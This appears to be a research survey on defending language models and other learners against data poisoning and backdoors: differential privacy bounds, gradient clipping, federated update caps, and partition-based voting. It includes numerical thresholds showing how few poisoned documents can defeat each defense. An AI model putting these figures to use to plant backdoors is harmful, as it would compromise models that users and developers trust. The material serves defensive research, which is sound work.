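Abadi and colleagues developed differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD) to protect the privacy of training data. DP-SGD clips each example's gradient to a maximum length C, sums the clipped gradients across the batch, and adds random noise with a standard deviation of σC to every entry of the sum. It then averages the result and updates the parameters as usual. Because of the clipping, one example can change the sum by at most C. If the noise is of a similar size, an observer can learn little from the trained model about whether any particular example was in the data.

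Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, use the same property as a defense against poisoning. Take two datasets that differ in one example, and let p and p′ be the probabilities that training on each of them produces a model with some property, such as a particular backdoor. The training method is differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets and every property,

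p′ ≤ e^ε · p + δ

A smaller ε means a stronger guarantee, and δ is a tiny extra allowance.

If δ is zero, each example the attacker changes can raise the probability of a backdoor by at most a factor of e^ε, so k examples can raise it by at most a factor of e^(kε). Suppose a model trained without poison would have the backdoor with a probability of 0.001. The bound reaches 1 when kε is ln 1,000, or about 6.9, and beyond that point the guarantee provides no protection. For the bound to stay below 1 with 250 poisoned examples, ε would have to be below about 0.028.

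If δ is above zero, every changed example also adds δ, and later changes multiply what earlier ones added. Starting from a probability of p₀, the bound after k changes is

p_k ≤ e^(kε) · p₀ + δ · (e^(kε) − 1) / (e^ε − 1)

The second term can make the bound useless even for an outcome that never occurs in clean training. Ma and colleagues derive a similar term and note that, when this term is present, an attacker with enough examples might achieve the goal perfectly. A guarantee with δ = 0 rules this out.

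The technical report *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a Google language model with 1 billion parameters, then the largest open-weight model trained with differential privacy from the start. Its guarantee has ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. For the backdoor with a starting probability of 0.001, the guarantee limits the probability to 0.7% after one poisoned item, 5% after two and 40% after three. With four, the calculated limit exceeds 100%, so the guarantee no longer restricts the backdoor. With 13, the δ term alone exceeds 1, so there is no limit whatever the starting probability.

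The guarantee protects a single sequence of 1,024 tokens, not a whole document. The documents that Souly and colleagues used to implant gibberish averaged 1,680 tokens, so each would span two or three sequences. Repeated sequences also count separately, and Google's training mixture could contain up to seven copies of a document. Even without repetition, 250 such documents would count as at least 500 sequences, and ε would have to be below about 0.014.

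A group of examples can have an effect larger than the noise that hides a single one, as a rough calculation shows. VaultGemma trained for 100,000 steps with a σ of 0.61. The noise at each step is independent and partly cancels out, so over T steps it adds up to about σC√T in any given direction, or 194C here. One example that comes up once adds at most C, but 250 examples whose gradients all point in the same direction could add 250C, more than the noise. This assumes plain gradient descent at a constant learning rate and ignores any opposing effect from clean data.

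### More protection than the guarantee promises

The guarantee is a worst-case bound, so actual attacks may achieve much less. Ma and colleagues tested this by poisoning small private models, including a linear classifier with an ε of 0.1. Changing 10 of 317 training examples had little effect. The attacks grew stronger as the number rose from 20 to 100 and when ε was larger, but they always fell short of what the bound allowed. Ma and colleagues suggest that the bound may be loose, because it uses no information about the learner except its privacy, or that better attacks may exist.

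Clipping and noise can help even when the noise is too weak for a meaningful privacy guarantee. In *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020) observed that poisoned examples usually had longer gradients than clean ones, so capping gradient length shortened them more. In their experiments, an attacker added a single training example to make a classifier misclassify one particular input. On a dataset of shopping records, clipping alone reduced the attack's success rate from 47% to 9%. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the rate from 50% to 21%, but the model lost almost half of its accuracy.

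Clipping was much less effective when the attacker could add several poisoned examples for the same input. On the shopping records, the attack's success rate stayed above 94% at every cap the researchers tried, although the average number of poisoned examples needed rose from 1.1 to 5.4. Adding enough noise to reduce the success rate to 7% cut the model's accuracy by three-quarters. In a different attack, meant to lower overall accuracy, clipping halved the damage from randomly wrong labels but did not help against a stronger form of poison.

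Clipping alone gives no guarantee because it limits how far an example moves the parameters, not how much that movement changes the model's behavior. If training involves no randomness, even a tiny movement may change the model's answer to some input. One added example could then raise the probability of a wrong answer from 0 to 1, which no value of ε allows when δ is small. Noise prevents such jumps because any model that training could produce with the example, it could also produce without it, with a similar probability.

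The noise also stops Adam from undoing the cap the way it can undo a small example weight, because every parameter now gets noise at every step, even parameters that clean data never trains. The formal guarantee holds for any optimizer, because the optimizer only receives sums that already include the clipping and the noise.

*Amulet* (2025) reports a test of DP-SGD on a larger language model. The researchers fine-tuned a Llama model with 3 billion parameters to classify 67,349 short film reviews as positive or negative, and poisoned some of the reviews to implant a backdoor. They ran each setting five times. These are the average attack success rates:

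| Poisoned reviews | Ordinary training | DP-SGD, ε = 8 | DP-SGD, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 17% | 2% | 1% |
| 67 | 99% | 4% | 2% |
| 673 | 100% | 55% | 50% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 97% | 99% |

Private training lowered accuracy by at most 2 percentage points when ε was 8, and by at most 7.6 points when it was 1. *Amulet* relates the pattern to the group bound, but the bound cannot explain why the defense worked against 67 poisoned reviews. Even when ε is 1, the bound stops limiting an outcome that starts with a probability of 0.001 once there are seven examples. *Amulet* also offers a more convincing explanation, which is that clipping and noise can suppress 67 poisoned reviews because they are a few outliers, whereas thousands form a group whose gradients point the same way. The eightfold difference in ε had little effect on the success rate, so the protection may have come largely from clipping.

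The experiment tested nothing between 67 and 673 poisoned examples, a range that includes the 250 that were enough in pretraining. It also used a single dataset size, so it does not show whether the number or the share of poisoned examples matters under DP-SGD. Results for other models are mixed. *Amulet* cites earlier work on simpler models, where private training increased the damage from poisoning because the privacy method and the poison both reduced accuracy on the same records.

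### Caps on whole contributors

Researchers have tested caps most severely in federated learning, where many devices train a shared model on their own data and a server averages their updates. Capping the length of each update limits a device's total contribution to the average, however many examples the device holds. The test is severe because an attacker who controls a device can send any update, whereas one who poisons web text can influence the gradients only through the text.

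Sun, Kairouz and colleagues found in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019) that capping the length of each update could work well. They used handwritten digits from 3,383 people, and the attackers tried to make the model read certain people's 7s as 1s. In most rounds, 90% of honest updates had a length below 2. A cap of 3 stopped the attack with almost no loss of accuracy on other digits. A cap of 5 was not enough alone, but it largely worked when the server also added a little noise, less than a useful privacy guarantee would normally require.

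Behaviors limited to rare inputs were much harder to stop. *Attack of the Tails* (Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2020) tested behaviors such as labeling one airline's planes as trucks, when the ordinary training data had no pictures of those planes. Some of the attacks succeeded despite caps, weak noise and three other defenses.

The two studies differ in what data the honest devices held. In Sun and colleagues' study, honest devices held correctly labeled examples of the targeted digits, so their updates could correct the behavior. When Wang and colleagues gave honest devices some of the rare examples with correct labels, their attacks also weakened, but stayed fairly strong even when honest devices held half of those examples. A cap therefore seems to work best when clean data counteracts the poisoned data. A backdoor whose trigger never appears in clean data is closer to the case of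 the missing airline.

Protection was also only partial in tests on text. In *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020), a cap reduced the success rates of three backdoors in a model trained on Reddit comments to between 60% and 70%. Adding enough noise for a formal guarantee (ε = 1.7) reduced them further, to between 43% and 55%.

### Letting many models vote

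Another kind of cap limits how many models each example can influence. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each, and takes a majority vote. A fixed rule assigns every example to one part, so a poisoned example can affect only one model.

Suppose the most popular answer gets V₁ votes and the next gets V₂. In the worst case, each poisoned example takes a vote from the leading answer and gives it to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. The result is certain to stay the same after k changes to the data if

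V₁ − V₂ ≥ 2k + 1

For example, if 1,001 models vote and the leading answer wins by 800 to 150, no attacker can change the result with 324 or fewer poisoned examples. The guarantee assumes that a single poisoned example gives the attacker full control of a model, so it does not depend on how the attack works.

*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that this guarantee also covers backdoors, as long as the trigger would not fool models trained without poison. It covers them because it holds for every input, including one that contains the trigger.

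The strength of the protection depends on how much data each model needs. On handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi could guarantee the predictions for at least half of the test images against more than 500 inserted images, but on CIFAR-10 against only nine. A model can learn digits from a small part of the data, so the developer can train many models. Recognizing the objects in CIFAR-10's photographs takes more data per model, so fewer models can vote.

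Text generation adds a difficulty, because changing one token affects all the later ones. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) extends voting to this case. It distinguishes between stability, which means that poison cannot change the output at all, and validity, which means that poison cannot produce a particular harmful output. Validity is often easier to guarantee. Suppose 100 models vote on the next token, with 60 votes for the normal one, 30 for a harmless alternative and 10 for a harmful one. About 15 poisoned examples could make the alternative win, but the harmful token would need 26.

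Ghitu and Wicker could guarantee that an agent's commands would remain valid despite changes to up to 0.5% of the training data. When they tested backdoor attacks, having multiple models vote reduced the attacks' success rates from 40–48% to below 6%. The main drawback is the computation needed to use the system, because every model has to run for every token. Training only part of each model made the system faster but weakened the guarantee.

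The results concern post-training data. If all the voters start from the same pretrained model, they can all inherit a backdoor from it, and voting then offers no protection against it. Guaranteeing protection against poisoned pretraining data would require pretraining every voter separately.

### How much poison could any learner tolerate?

Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, propose a limit that would apply to every possible defense. If even the most data-efficient learner needs n clean examples to answer a certain input correctly, then according to the conjecture, no learner can tolerate more than N/n poisoned examples in a dataset of N, up to a constant factor. If a task needs 1,000 clean examples and the dataset has a million, the limit is on the order of 1,000 poisoned examples.

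Suppose two possible versions of the world require different answers to the same input, and their data differ in a fraction d of cases. A learner needs at least on the order of 1/d examples to tell the two versions apart. An attacker can make a dataset of N examples from one version look exactly like a dataset from the other by changing about dN of them. As d shrinks, the learner therefore needs more clean data, while the attacker needs to change fewer examples.

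The researchers proved the conjecture for several simplified tasks. One is pure memorization, where m inputs are equally common and their labels are unrelated. A learner needs on the order of m examples to have a good chance of seeing any particular input. In a dataset of N examples, that input appears about N/m times, so changing about N/m examples can remove all the evidence for the correct label.

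If the conjecture is true, voting comes within a constant factor of the best possible defense, provided that its models learn as efficiently as possible from their data. Splitting N examples into parts of size n gives N/n models, and the attacker has to corrupt a fixed fraction of them. If the models can learn from less data, the parts can be smaller, so there are more models and the attacker has to corrupt more of them. On CIFAR-10, the researchers doubled the amount of poison that voting could tolerate, without losing accuracy, by training the models on more varied, altered copies of the images.

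For a fixed task, the limit of N/n grows in proportion to the dataset. By contrast, the number of poisoned examples needed to backdoor an ordinary language model stayed nearly constant as the clean data grew. This suggests that the weakness comes from the learner as well as the data. A large clean dataset contains enough evidence to outvote a few hundred poisoned documents, but in ordinary training those documents influence a single model and no vote takes place.

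It is much less clear that voting is a practical way to protect a capable language model. To guarantee an answer against 250 poisoned documents, a developer would need at least 501 models, even if they all agreed. Splitting the 260 billion tokens of the largest model that Souly and colleagues trained from scratch would give each model about 520 million. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for only 26 million parameters. Models that small might reliably avoid gibberish, but they could not answer difficult questions.

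The guarantee may also be far too pessimistic, because one poisoned document is unlikely to take over a model. If each voter needed more than 100 poisoned documents, as the models that Souly and colleagues trained did, an attacker would need over 25,000 to control 251 of the 501 voters. But nobody knows whether the same threshold applies to models as small as these voters.

The conjecture considers one input at a time. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) argues that it may overestimate how much an attack can reduce a model's overall accuracy, because the poison that changes the answer to one input may not change the answer to another. This objection may matter less for backdoors, which use the same trigger on many inputs.

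### The cost to rare examples

A guarantee that limits what a model can learn from 250 poisoned documents also limits what it can learn from any 250 legitimate ones. Suppose a backdoor behavior has a probability of 0.1% without poisoning, and a developer wants to keep it below 1% even if 250 poisoned examples are added. Ignoring δ, kε can be at most ln 10, or about 2.3, so with k = 250, ε can be at most about 0.009. Under the same guarantee, if the model would answer a question correctly with a probability of 0.1% when no training document contained the answer, adding 250 accurate documents could not raise that probability above 1%.

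Since Feldman's theorem links accuracy on long-tailed data to fitting rare examples, private training should especially reduce knowledge of rare facts. VaultGemma's test scores fit this prediction. Compared with Gemma 3 1B, a Google model of similar size trained in the ordinary way, it scored 3 percentage points lower on questions about everyday social situations (46% against 49%) but 29 points lower on trivia (11% against 40%). The comparison is imperfect because Gemma 3 was also trained with newer methods and on different data.

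*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) found a similar gap in factual accuracy. When the models wrote about science topics, VaultGemma averaged 39.5%, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3 1B and 39.1% for GPT-2, a much older model with 1.5 billion parameters. This agrees with the estimate in *VaultGemma* that private training produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from roughly five years earlier.

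In return, VaultGemma appears to memorize much less. Its team took about a million samples of training text, gave the model the first 50 tokens of each, and checked whether it produced the next 50. They detected no memorization, even of approximate copies, whereas every earlier and later Gemma model they tested had memorized some text. They did not test for backdoors.

As Wang and colleagues added more noise to stop the airline backdoor in their federated experiments, accuracy on correctly labeled pictures of those planes fell more than accuracy on the whole test set. Another defense, which accepted only the update most similar to the others, blocked the attacker but also never accepted an update from any of the ten honest devices that held pictures of the rare planes. In their survey of memorization, Li and colleagues similarly warn that when privacy methods stop a model from memorizing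 errors, they also discard unusual but valid examples that matter for fairness.

Voting also loses rare facts. If only one document contains a fact, only one of the voting models can learn it from the data, and the others will outvote that model. A developer could reduce this problem by using the vote only for a few sensitive decisions, such as whether an agent should transfer money, and an ordinary model for everything else. The guarantee would then cover only those decisions, and a backdoor could still affect the ordinary model's output.
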